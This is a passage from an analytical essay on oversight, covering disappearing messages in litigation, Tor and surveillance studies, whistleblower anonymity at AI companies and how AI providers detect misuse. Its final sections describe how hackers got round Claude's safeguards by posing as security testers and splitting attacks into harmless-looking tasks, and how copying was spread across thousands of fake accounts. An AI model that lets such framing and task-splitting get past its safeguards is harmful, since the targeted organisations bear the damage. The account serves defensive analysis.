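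In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Infobae. The judge accepted the verdict and closed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury ruled on timing, the case is poor evidence about whether missing texts can change a verdict.

### When deleting messages is against the rules

American companies may generally delete ordinary business messages, unless a specific law or a legal dispute requires them to keep them. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. In the federal courts that cover Texas, a party accused of breaching it loses on this point if three things are true:

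1. It had a duty to preserve the information.
2. It broke the duty culpably, and not by an innocent accident.
3. The loss harmed the other side's case.

The penalty for losing electronic evidence depends on intent. If the loss harmed the opponent but was not meant to deprive it of the evidence, the judge may order whatever is necessary to repair the harm. If the party that lost the evidence meant to deprive its opponent of it, the judge may presume that the missing messages were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. A judge who finds this intent does not need separate proof of harm.

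The starting date matters when messages last only a week. Suppose two executives agree on something in January and the first sign of a lawsuit comes in June. By then a one-week timer has deleted their January messages, and they have broken no duty to the court. OpenAI therefore argues for an early date, saying that Musk's companies should have expected a lawsuit from the day Apple announced the deal, when he threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. xAI could argue that an angry post is not a plan to sue. Musk did not publicly promise "immediate legal action" until August 2025, after the witness had left.

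OpenAI also argues that Musk's companies already had to keep evidence for other litigation, including a case against OpenAI. It counts more than 1,000 lawsuits in five years involving Musk or companies he controls. A group that is almost always in court can rarely claim it had no duty to keep anything. But each lawsuit creates a duty to keep only the messages relevant to it, so even 1,000 lawsuits do not create a general duty to keep records.

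OpenAI asked the court to order xAI's executives to stop using disappearing messages for business or preserve them in full, and to have a neutral expert investigate what was gone. It did not ask for an immediate ruling in its favour, but heavier penalties could follow once the court knew more. Its brief cites cases in which judges have imposed such penalties. In a case between the self-driving company WeRide and a former executive, the judge ended the case by ruling against the side whose chief executive had introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff they had "better" use it. An Arkansas court called another party's use of such an app intentional, bad-faith destruction of evidence. OpenAI picked these examples to support its request, so they show that judges can be severe but not how often they are.

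### Whether the penalties deter anyone

A penalty for deleting messages deters a company only if it costs the company more than keeping them would have. Suppose a company faces a $1 billion claim and has a 30% chance of losing without its executives' messages, but an 80% chance if the other side reads them.

| What happens | Chance of losing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the messages and hands them over | 80% | $800 million |
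| It deletes them and nobody proves anything | 30% | $300 million |
| It deletes them and the jury hears that it should assume the worst | 60% | $600 million |
| It deletes them and the judge decides the case against it | 100% | $1 billion |

With these invented numbers, a warning to the jury doesn't deter deletion, because the company saves $200 million on average by deleting even if the court always catches it. The threat of losing the whole case deters deletion only if the company expects the court to find intent and impose that penalty more than 71% of the time. Deletion does the most damage in the cases that matter most, because the worse the messages are, the less a company has to lose by deleting them.

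This leaves out several reasons to keep records. Destroying evidence can be a crime, and a manager who would risk the company's money may not risk prison. A timer also deletes messages before anyone knows whether they will help or hurt the company's case. xAI is a plaintiff and has to prove that the Apple deal harmed it. If its executives discussed that harm in chats that have since been deleted, xAI may have lost some of its best evidence.

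Disappearing messages weaken oversight more outside the courtroom, because a company may face no claim if nobody knows what its executives agreed. In the example of the AI executive who gives an official early access in return for letting an inquiry lapse, no lawsuit is expected during the week the messages exist, so the executive would probably break no duty to preserve evidence by letting them disappear. Only the official, who has to keep public records, would clearly be doing something wrong by letting them disappear.

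Even preserved messages reach a court only if someone brings a lawsuit that makes them relevant. In the May order, Ray let X and xAI have files from Apple's head of software but not from its chief executive, because they had not shown that the chief executive had unique evidence. He also refused them most internal documents about how Apple's staff may use AI. These limits protect companies from speculative searches of their files, but they make a private lawsuit an unreliable way to find out about an abuse of power. If Musk or anyone else had emails about a bargain with an official, OpenAI's lawyers would have no right to them unless they were relevant to the dispute over the iPhone.

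### Amazon, FTX and the Yemen chat

The other cases do not concern AI. In November 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission published previously hidden parts of a lawsuit that accuses Amazon of monopolising online shopping. It alleged that the company's executives "systematically and intentionally deleted internal communications" using Signal's disappearing messages (Sternlicht, 2023, *Disappearing messages on Signal and Snapchat are cause for skepticism by regulators*). This is an accusation, not a court's finding. Unlike a rival company, the Commission sues on behalf of the public, but it also depends on documents that executives choose to keep.

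On the day those parts came out, a New York jury deliberated for about four and a half hours and convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, who had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, of all seven charges, including wire fraud. Prosecutors said he and his inner circle had used Signal groups with automatic deletion, but they proved a major fraud without the deleted messages.

That result fits the view that investigators can usually work around missing chats, but this kind of fraud is relatively easy to investigate because an exchange that loses its customers' money leaves behind angry customers and bank records. A secret understanding about who gets a model first may produce neither. It may also look like an ordinary business decision from outside, in which case the messages are the only evidence of its purpose.

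The best-known government case is a Signal group in which senior members of the Trump administration discussed military strikes in Yemen in March 2025. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued over the officials' failure to preserve the messages and said several of them had turned on automatic deletion. Judge James Boasberg ordered the administration to preserve any records from the chat dated 11 to 15 March.

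The officials told the court that they had taken steps to comply. American Oversight replied that their declarations lacked important details and that none of the officials had sworn to saving the whole chat. It also alleged that the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had failed to follow the order, Michigan Public (2025) reported. An order to preserve messages can come too late if a timer is already set to delete them. A judge also cannot easily check a general assurance that officials have saved what they could.

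OpenAI later cited Boasberg's order in its own case. He had made the officials file declarations explaining what they had done to preserve the messages, and OpenAI wanted xAI to certify its compliance in the same way. Such a declaration gives each signer a reason to search carefully, since a false one could have legal consequences, but it does not recover deleted messages.

### Keeping records without weakening encryption

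In these disputes, the people who wanted the messages asked the participants for them, so the real or alleged obstacle was deletion rather than encryption. The table gives a rough judgement of what would have changed if everyone had still used their encrypted apps but had been under a standing duty to keep business or official messages.

| Case | What is missing | Effect of a standing duty to keep records |
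|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's motion against xAI | Executives' chats, if the former finance chief is right | Large. The parties could not argue about when the duty began |
| Twitter's case against Musk | Signal messages that a judge thought were probably lost | Probably large, if the people involved had obeyed it |
| The regulator's case against Amazon | Executives' chats, according to the regulator | Unknown, because the allegation is unproven |
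| Prosecution of Bankman-Fried | Group chats with automatic deletion | Small. The jury convicted him anyway, and a fraudster might ignore the duty |
| The officials' chat about Yemen | Possibly part of the conversation | Small on paper. They already had to keep official records |

An unenforced duty to keep work messages would fail much as the present duties do. The most useful change would be to stop letting individuals choose whether to keep their messages. An employer could require staff to use a version of an encrypted app that archives each work message automatically. A regulator or court would need a legal basis to open the archive, as it does with company email now.

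A standing duty to keep messages does not have to mean keeping them forever. A company could set a period of, say, seven years for senior leaders' messages about who may use its models, and let everything else expire sooner. The archive would attract hackers, rivals and foreign intelligence agencies, but restricting the duty to certain people and decisions would limit the harm from a break-in. Exceptional access creates a similar risk for a whole population, whereas this archive would contain only the work messages of people who hold power.

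The duty would be much easier to check than the messages. An auditor could ask to see the retention settings on executives' work phones without reading any chats. The auditor could also count records. If a company made a major decision about a new model and its leaders' archive held only three emails from that month, someone should ask where the leaders discussed it. xAI's former finance chief noticed something similar when he compared the company's email traffic with that of his previous employers. A low count proves nothing on its own, though, because small companies often settle things face to face.

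People who want to hide something could avoid a rule about messages by switching to phone calls or private meetings. A rule that decision-makers must write down what they decided and why would also cover decisions made that way. Decision-makers could lie about their reasons, but an investigator could check the written record against model logs, contracts and what other participants remember. Unlike most deleted messages, a false entry would itself be evidence.

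Honest staff may be less willing to raise a half-formed safety concern or admit a mistake if they know that an archive keeps every message. That is an argument for keeping the archive closed unless someone has a good reason to open it, and for leaving out junior employees' casual conversations. It is a weaker argument for letting a chief executive decide that the most sensitive conversations should be deleted first.

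### The cases nobody hears about

In all of these cases, somebody found out. If people hid a plot or bargain completely by deleting their messages, there would be no lawsuit, so it is very hard to judge from known cases how often secret messaging works.

Suppose companies and officials made 200 improper deals. In 100 of them the participants kept their messages, and 30 of those deals became public. In the other 100 they deleted everything, and only 3 became public. Deletion would have cut the chance of exposure by 90%. But a researcher who studied the 33 known deals would see that investigators had found messages in 30 of them, and might reasonably conclude that deletion is rare and that overseers usually get what they need.

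The same 33 cases could also have a harmless explanation. Perhaps only 18 of the 200 deals involved deletion, and about one in six deals became public whether or not anyone deleted messages. That would again give about 30 known cases with messages and three without. The known cases fit both explanations, so collecting more of them would not show which is right.

Occasionally someone outside a powerful organisation notices that an investigation has failed. Sternlicht interviewed a Florida mother who believed that a 20-year-old drug dealer had used Snapchat, an app with disappearing messages, to coerce her 13-year-old daughter. The man was never booked, and the mother said the missing messages made it almost impossible to prove who he was. This is one person's account, and the alleged crime had nothing to do with companies or governments, but she knew there was something to investigate because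 it had happened to her family. The public would have no such victim to alert it to a bargain over access to an AI model.

Known cases still show that some executives and officials use disappearing messages for serious business, and a judge has found that relevant messages were probably lost for good. FTX shows that deletion does not always defeat an investigation. Estimating how often oversight fails would require different evidence, such as random checks of decision-makers' records that do not wait for a scandal. An inspector could pick 50 decisions about access to powerful models each year and check whether the people involved could still produce their messages about them. If they could do so for 48 decisions, secret deletion would look like a minor problem at those companies. If they could do so for only 20, overseers would know that most of the record was missing, without needing to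 know in advance what any of it said.

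## What anonymity does for dissidents, journalists and AI whistleblowers

Unless somebody has the authority to order random checks, overseers mostly learn of a hidden deal when someone who knows about it decides to talk, and many people will talk only if nobody can identify them. Defenders of privacy therefore expect anonymity tools to help dissidents, journalists and insiders most, while Brin expected elites to make better use of them. The two groups are hard to compare directly because the tools conceal who uses them. But researchers have measured where people use Tor, what kinds of sites they visit with it, and how people behave when they think a government is watching.

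### Where people use Tor

Jardine (2018), in *Tor, what is it good for?*, compared Tor use in 157 countries from 2011 to 2013. He measured repression by adding Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties. The total runs from 2 in the freest countries to 14 in the most repressive.

He expected repression to increase people's need for anonymity but also to make Tor harder and riskier to use, since a government can block the network or scrutinize anyone who connects to it. He predicted that people in half-free countries would use Tor least, because they have neither a pressing need nor an easy opportunity.

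People can enter the network in two ways. Most connect through relays whose addresses are public, which makes them easy to block. Bridges are entry points that the Tor Project does not list publicly, so they suit people whose governments block the relays. If *R* is the repression score, Jardine's simplest model puts yearly bridge use per 100,000 internet users at

283 − 75*R* + 5.26*R*²

The table applies this equation and the matching one for relays to four of his example countries. Each figure is the model's value for any country with that score, not a count from the country itself.

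| Country | Repression score | Bridge use | Relay use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 154 | 28,800 |
| Guatemala | 7 | 16 | 10,200 |
| Venezuela | 10 | 59 | 8,000 |
| Uzbekistan | 14 | 264 | 15,600 |

Jardine's figures for the changes differ slightly from the equation's (he gives a fall of 166 in bridge use from Canada to Guatemala, where the equation gives 138), but both show a U shape. The U shape appeared in nearly every version of the analysis, including ones that allowed for wealth, education and internet access.

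Bridge use is highest in the most repressive countries, which fits the idea that people there use Tor to get around censorship. But far more people use relays than bridges, and relay use is almost twice as high in the freest countries as in the most repressive ones. Repression explains only a small part of the differences between countries, about 5% of the variation in bridge use in the simplest model.

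National averages also don't show who is using Tor. Extra connections from Uzbekistan could come from dissidents, people who want to watch a blocked video, or criminals. Jardine acknowledged that his data could confirm the U shape but not people's reasons for using Tor.

### What people do with it

Tor lets people visit ordinary websites anonymously. It also supports hidden services, or onion sites, which people can reach only through Tor and which hide the location of their servers. Drug markets and child abuse sites use them because the police cannot easily find the servers.

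*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) uses data from Tor entry nodes to estimate that about 6.7% of Tor users in the average country visit hidden services on an average day. The share was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates "free", 6.7% in "partly free" ones and 4.8% in those rated "not free". The paper treats hidden services as a rough sign of harmful use and the ordinary web as a rough sign of beneficial use, and concludes that the potential harms cluster in free countries.

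These averages give Liechtenstein the same weight as the United States, so they are not shares of all Tor users. Andrew Lindner, one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post, *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, that some small free countries had very few Tor users but an unusually high share on hidden services. Among the countries with the most users, the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had somewhat higher shares, while the great majority of users in Iran, Russia and China went to ordinary websites.

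A visit to a hidden service is not necessarily harmful. A source who used one to send documents to a newspaper would count on the harmful side, while someone who used Tor to attack an ordinary website would count on the beneficial side. Lindner accepted that neither category is pure, but thought it would be "willfully naïve" to deny that most hidden-service traffic goes to content that is bad for society. He was worried about weapons, malware, hard drugs and child abuse, but not very worried about adults buying marijuana.

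The importance of the objection depends on the error rate. Counting all hidden-service visitors as harmful and everybody else as harmless makes the harmful share 3 percentage points higher in free countries than in unfree ones. If only half of those visitors and 2% of everybody else do something harmful, the share is 5.7% in free countries and 4.3% in unfree ones, a gap of 1.4 points.

Evidence about the content of onion services varies greatly with what researchers count. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 analysis in which 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6%, shared child abuse material. A study cited in a Lawfare article measured visits instead and attributed 83% of onion-service traffic to child abuse sites. A few very popular sites could explain the difference, but so could automated traffic. *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving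 Measurement* (Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues, 2018) found that more than 90% of attempted connections to onion services failed, which suggests that raw counts of activity are a poor guide to how many people reach a service.

Estimates of the benefits are just as rough. Mani and colleagues found that about 40% of the sites accessed over Tor were on the Tor Project's own domain and about 10% were on Amazon's. Much of this traffic probably has little to do with exposing abuses of power.

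A percentage of users is also a bad measure of total harm. If one visitor to a hidden service pays for the abuse of a child, a thousand people reading the news in private do not make up for it. *Investigating child sexual abuse material* reports that the 2013 researchers wanted an end to support for developing hidden services. The Lawfare article objects that these services escape the public scrutiny that has pushed other platforms to remove harmful content, and that the Tor Project has taken steps that prevent new measurements of hidden sites' popularity.

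That is a stronger argument against hidden services than against anonymous browsing. On the 2020 figures, about 95% of Tor users in an average unfree country could go on as before if hidden services disappeared. Sources who use a newspaper's onion site and publishers who need to hide their servers from a government would lose something. They may be few, but they include some of the people who matter most for oversight.

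The studies support the claim that people in repressive countries use Tor mainly to reach the open web, and that they use its censorship-resistant entry points more than people elsewhere do. They don't settle whether Brin was right about elites, because the data would not reveal a minister or chief executive who used Tor, and very few such users would be enough to cause a country serious problems.

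### How surveillance changes what people read and say

Anonymity is more valuable when people would otherwise keep quiet. Researchers call it a "chilling effect" when people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being watched.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examines whether people became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme. Penney took the terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and found 48 matching English articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together, the articles had over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

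Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013 and measured the gap between them at that point. The gap was about 854,000 views, almost 30% of the total for May. Views then rose modestly again, at a rate not significantly different from before.

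The news could have affected any group of readers, so Penney had no true control group. He used total traffic to English Wikipedia to allow for general changes. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that his counts of article views covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could explain part of the lower average, though a gradual move to phones is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month.

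Two unusual months cast more doubt on the 30% figure. During the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014, the article on Hamas had 929,000 and 1.22 million views, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Because the second spike came near the end of the study, it tilts the later trend line upwards and lowers its starting point, which makes the drop in June 2013 look larger. Penney identified both months as outliers, and his method was to report results with and without them.

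An earlier study of Google searches, the model for Penney's, found that searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5%, according to The Signpost. The news probably discouraged some people from reading about terrorism, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Reading an encyclopedia article is also far less risky than contacting a journalist.

An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other news. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026), Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Karpa randomly assigned each person to receive a reminder that the government could access information about online activity, an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential, or neither. The survey then asked whether three things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion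 of Ukraine. People could refuse to answer.

The reminder raised refusals by an average of 3.3 percentage points. (One table in the paper gives the effect as 0.003, evidently a typo for 0.033.) Most of the effect came from the question about protest, which about 32.5% of people with a reminder refused to answer, compared with 28.6% of those without one. A question about long working hours, which Karpa included as a check, showed no effect.

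The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Followers of foreign media were generally more willing to answer, so the reminder had the most effect on people who would otherwise have spoken. Karpa warned that the others may already have been too cautious for a reminder to make much difference.

Karpa's privacy assurance did not make people any more willing to answer, which is awkward for supporters of anonymity tools. He suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that his message was too bland. Respondents may also have had good reason not to believe the assurance. The survey paid them through their phone numbers, and Kazakhstan requires people to register their SIM cards with an ID, so the number they had just entered could identify them.

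The experiment shows that a hint of surveillance can silence a few people in every hundred, but it doesn't show that encryption gets them to speak again. It tested one sentence in a paid survey, not months of using a tool that friends trust. Other work that Karpa cites found that people used circumvention tools to regain access to blocked websites, and that online anonymity was associated with more willingness to discuss sensitive topics.

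Self-censorship also occurs in democracies. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. At each of 19 prompts, they randomly varied how strongly they exposed each participant to accounts of companies and governments collecting data. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details when their exposure was higher than usual for them. But people who saw more of the accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, which suggests the reaction was temporary. The study measured reported comfort rather than behavior, so participants may have gone on searching and posting much as before.

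### The reporter's phone

Encryption and Tor protect a message on its way between two devices, but they don't stop spyware, which is software that secretly takes control of a phone or computer. Spyware can read a message after the phone has decrypted it, record what the owner types, or switch on the microphone. The lock symbol on the screen still correctly shows that the connection is encrypted, so a reporter has no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

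A government can also weaken devices openly. In 2019, as Karpa describes, Kazakhstan forced people to install a digital certificate that could decrypt traffic passing through the country's largest internet provider. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine. Once a phone trusts the government's certificate, the provider can pose as the website, read what the user sends and pass it on. The system ran for only about three weeks and mostly targeted social media and communication services. It would not by itself have exposed messages that an app encrypts from phone to phone, but spyware would.

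Journalists are particularly vulnerable because breaking into one phone can expose many people. If breaking into a phone costs $1,000, as in the earlier example of a city, an agency that targets a reporter with 50 confidential sources pays $20 per source. If the attack costs $100,000, the agency pays $2,000 per source. Encryption therefore gives less protection to people whose contacts are worth the price of a targeted attack.

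Disappearing messages limit what spyware on a reporter's phone can expose. If the reporter's app deletes chats after a week, spyware installed in June cannot read a conversation from March, although it can read everything from then on. A duty to keep records that covered only officials and company leaders would leave this protection in place. The source can also avoid the reporter's phone altogether by mailing documents or meeting in person.

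### What insiders at AI companies can reveal

Outsiders cannot test a model that only a company's staff can use, and they may not know it exists. They also cannot see who receives early access, which safety results the company's leaders ignored, or whether someone ordered engineers to remove a safeguard. An employee may be the only source of this information. If the people misusing an AI system control its logs and choose its auditors, an employee may also be the only check on them.

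Whether she speaks depends partly on what it could cost her. Let *b* be how much she values exposing the problem, *L* what she loses if the company identifies her, and *q* the chance that it does. She comes out ahead if *b* > *qL*, or

*q* < *b*/*L*

An engineer who values exposing misconduct at $200,000, and who would lose a job and shares worth $2 million if discovered, should report only if she puts the chance of discovery below 10%. Anonymity lowers that chance, and a law that makes the company compensate people it punishes lowers her loss. If she expected to recover half of the loss, she could accept a 20% chance of discovery.

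Employment contracts can discourage people from speaking out. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, usually in return for money. If breaking it allows the company to cancel shares that a former employee has already earned, she risks her savings as well as her next salary. This threat is especially powerful at AI companies, where shares can make up most of an employee's wealth. If the agreement is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether former staff are quiet because they signed it or because they have nothing to say.

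The wording of a whistleblower law matters as much as its penalties. A company may break no law when it gives a friendly agency early access to a model, or skips a safety test it had only informally promised to run. A law that covers only reports of illegal conduct would not protect an engineer who revealed either. A law limited to safety staff would also exclude many of the people most likely to object. As in Grimes's three cases, these may be bystanders, such as a data-centre technician or a payroll clerk.

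She also has to choose whom to tell.

| Recipient | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own hotline | Can examine secret material and fix a problem quickly | The people she accuses may control it |
| A regulator | Can demand documents and question managers | May have a part in the deal, or give her away through its questions |
| A journalist | Can tell the public without permission from either side | Cannot force anyone to produce evidence, and a published story contains clues |

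In the example of the executive and the official, one party controls the hotline and the other may control the regulator. A good system would therefore give the source more than one place to report, including one outside both the company and the agency. A hotline could still be the best choice for reporting an honest mistake, which is probably much more common than a plot.

### An anonymous report, step by step

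Suppose the engineer has seen in the company's logs that an agency used a model before its release. She decides to tell a reporter through an anonymous drop box on Tor. Each step can give her away:

1. She collects evidence. The company's system records who opened the log and when. If she copies a file, it may record that too, and a photograph of the screen may include her username.
2. She picks a device. Her work laptop may report everything she does to the security team, so she needs one that the company has never managed.
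3. She connects. Tor does not hide the fact that she is using it, and in an office where nobody else does, that may be enough.
4. She sends the material. A document can carry its author's name, its editing history or tiny differences that identify her copy.
5. The reporter checks the story. To ask the company for comment, he has to describe what he has learned, and the company can start looking before he publishes anything.
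6. The story appears. Its details show what the source knew, and quotations from her message may show how she writes.
7. The reporter has more questions. If she returns to the drop box for them, she takes the risk in step 3 again, and each new answer adds clues.

The differences between copies in step 4 can be impossible to notice. A company that writes a memo with two possible wordings in each of nine places can produce 2⁹, or 512, versions, enough to give each of 400 employees a different one. If a newspaper prints the memo, the company can look up whose copy it was. A reporter can avoid this by describing the memo in his own words, but readers then have to trust his description.

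Even without such tricks, the facts narrow the search. Perhaps all 400 staff knew about the model, 60 could open the logs, and 12 of them did so in the relevant month. With nothing else to go on, the company has a one in 12 chance of picking the right person, or about 8%, just below the engineer's limit of 10%. If only three of the 12 were in the office on a day the story mentions, the chance rises to 33% and she should stay quiet, unless the reporter leaves that detail out.

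Repeated disclosures are even more dangerous. If 30% of the staff have opened any given document, one leak leaves 120 suspects. A second leaves about 36 who have opened both, and a third leaves about 11. These figures assume that each document is opened by a roughly random set of staff. Colleagues on the same project tend to open the same files, which leaves more suspects.

Tor cannot protect a source whom the company identifies from the content of the story. This also makes anonymity weaker in the cases that matter most. When many people know about a problem, each possible source is fairly safe. A secret deal may have only five witnesses, who each face at least a 20% chance of discovery. If AI replaces many employees, the few who still know about a misuse will be easier to identify. Legal protection then becomes more important relative to technical protection, because a court can still make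 it expensive to punish witnesses who are too few to hide in a crowd.

A company can also act without being certain who made the report. It could dismiss all three suspects, or move them off sensitive work. Innocent colleagues may then be punished for a report they did not make, and the next person who notices something will know this can happen. A law should therefore protect people whom an employer suspects of reporting, as well as those who did.

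AI also makes the search cheaper. At the price in the earlier example, a model could read 40 short messages a day from each of 2,000 employees for about $1,500 a year. It could flag anyone who sounded unhappy or wrote like the anonymous source, though it would often be wrong.

### False reports, dangerous secrets and spies

Anonymity also protects liars. A rival or an employee with a grudge can accuse an executive without risking anything, and a false story can damage a person before anyone checks it. Requiring names would deter some false reports, but it would also deter honest engineers from coming forward. It seems better to keep an accusation private until someone has checked it.

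Even a quick check against company records can greatly reduce the number of anonymous reports that need a full investigation. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports a year, of which 10 are true. A check that keeps 90% of the true reports and rejects 95% of the false ones would leave 9 true reports and about 10 false ones, which is a manageable number to investigate. The check works best on claims that an outsider can test, such as a date, a contract number or the name of a log file. It is little help with a general claim such as "the leadership cannot be trusted", which contains no details to check.

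A second objection is that an insider could leak something dangerous, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards or instructions for making a weapon, and the leak could not be undone. But people can usually report misconduct without including the dangerous part. For example, an insider can tell an overseer that leaders hid a test result without sending the test's questions and answers. In the rare cases where the technical detail is itself the evidence, insiders should be able to send it to an official recipient with secure storage and qualified staff. If a newspaper is the only channel, a frightened employee may send everything she has and let the reporter decide what to publish.

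Foreign intelligence services could abuse anonymous channels as senders or recipients. An agent could pose as a whistleblower and send a forged document to cripple a rival country's leading AI company. He could also pose as a journalist or regulator and invite staff to send him secrets. The second trick may be more dangerous, since a sincere employee would help the spy while believing she was helping the public.

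Official channels can reduce the second risk by publishing their addresses widely, so that staff do not have to trust a stranger who contacts them first. Forgeries are harder to deal with. A recipient can ask for facts that only an insider would know, but a spy who has broken into the company may know them too. Recipients can protect the public by treating an anonymous document only as a reason to start an inquiry. Before acting on it, a regulator can demand the original from the company, and a reporter can look for a second source who obtained the information independently. These checks are slow, and a forgery that arrives the day before an important vote could do damage before they are finished.

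The same checks work badly when a report is true but the evidence was in messages set to disappear. An aide who reported the executive's deal with the official would be more believable if a record the executive did not control showed that the agency had used the model. She would also be safer, because an investigator who already had that record would not need to reveal that anyone had talked.

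## Whether AI providers can stop misuse without naming their users

Anonymity can also hide an AI company's customers from the company. A whistleblower who asks a model how to report her employer has good reason to want this, and so does a hacker who asks it to find weaknesses in a hospital's network. Ideally, the company could stop the hacker without learning who the whistleblower is.

Providers learn about their users from four kinds of record, and users can obscure each of them.

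| Record | What it can reveal | How users obscure it |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, email address, payment card | Throwaway addresses, stolen cards, other people's accounts |
| Connection data | Internet address and rough location | Tor, or a proxy that relays their traffic |
| Usage data | Times, volume and the software that sends the requests | Spreading requests over many accounts |
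| Content | What the user wants, and often who they are | Splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces |

Some business customers also get "zero data retention", which means that the provider does not keep their requests after answering them.

To catch misuse, a provider mostly needs to know which requests come from the same user, and it can often manage without the user's name. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a cyberattack. Each of the attacker's requests looks only slightly odd, so that it is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. After *n* such requests from one account, the odds that its owner is an attacker are

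2^*n* : 99,999

The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is about 0.002% after one request, 1% after ten and 91% after 20. If the attacker sends the 20 requests from 20 different accounts, the chance stays at 0.002% for each account. Real requests are not independent, so suspicion would grow more slowly, but the provider still loses most of its evidence if it cannot connect the accounts.

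### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

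The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work.

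Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It did not need the hackers' names to block their access, but by then they had already got into some of their targets.

An identity check might not have helped much, since a state agency can probably find employees with real passports. Anthropic is the only source for most of this. Its report does not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state and includes no reply from the Chinese government.

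### Copying through false accounts

Anthropic's other large case concerns distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

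In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. By September the company had accused seven Chinese developers of further copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them:

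| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The count for Alibaba is about five times the June count, although the periods overlap. The copying may have grown, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed.

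A request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To work out who was behind the accounts, it compared internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies confirmed its findings. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. If this account is right, false names did little to hide their users.

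The users behind the misuse were harder to stop than to identify. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Bans are a weak penalty when users can open new accounts for almost nothing.

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published its article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was one of the seven developers that Anthropic accused in September. NDTV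 Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment outside business hours.

China's Commerce Ministry answered similar American accusations by saying that there was no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Its statement is translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the ministry was denying the practice while also arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

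Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's accusations because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But its description of the method is plausible, and any provider that lets people open accounts cheaply would have the same problem.

### The case for identity checks

Content filters work badly when honest and dangerous users ask for the same thing. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could lead to medicines or weapons. It did not name the scientists or claim that they intended harm. In one case, a reseller's customer used the model Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for a project on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic's filter allowed the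 requests because the aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous.

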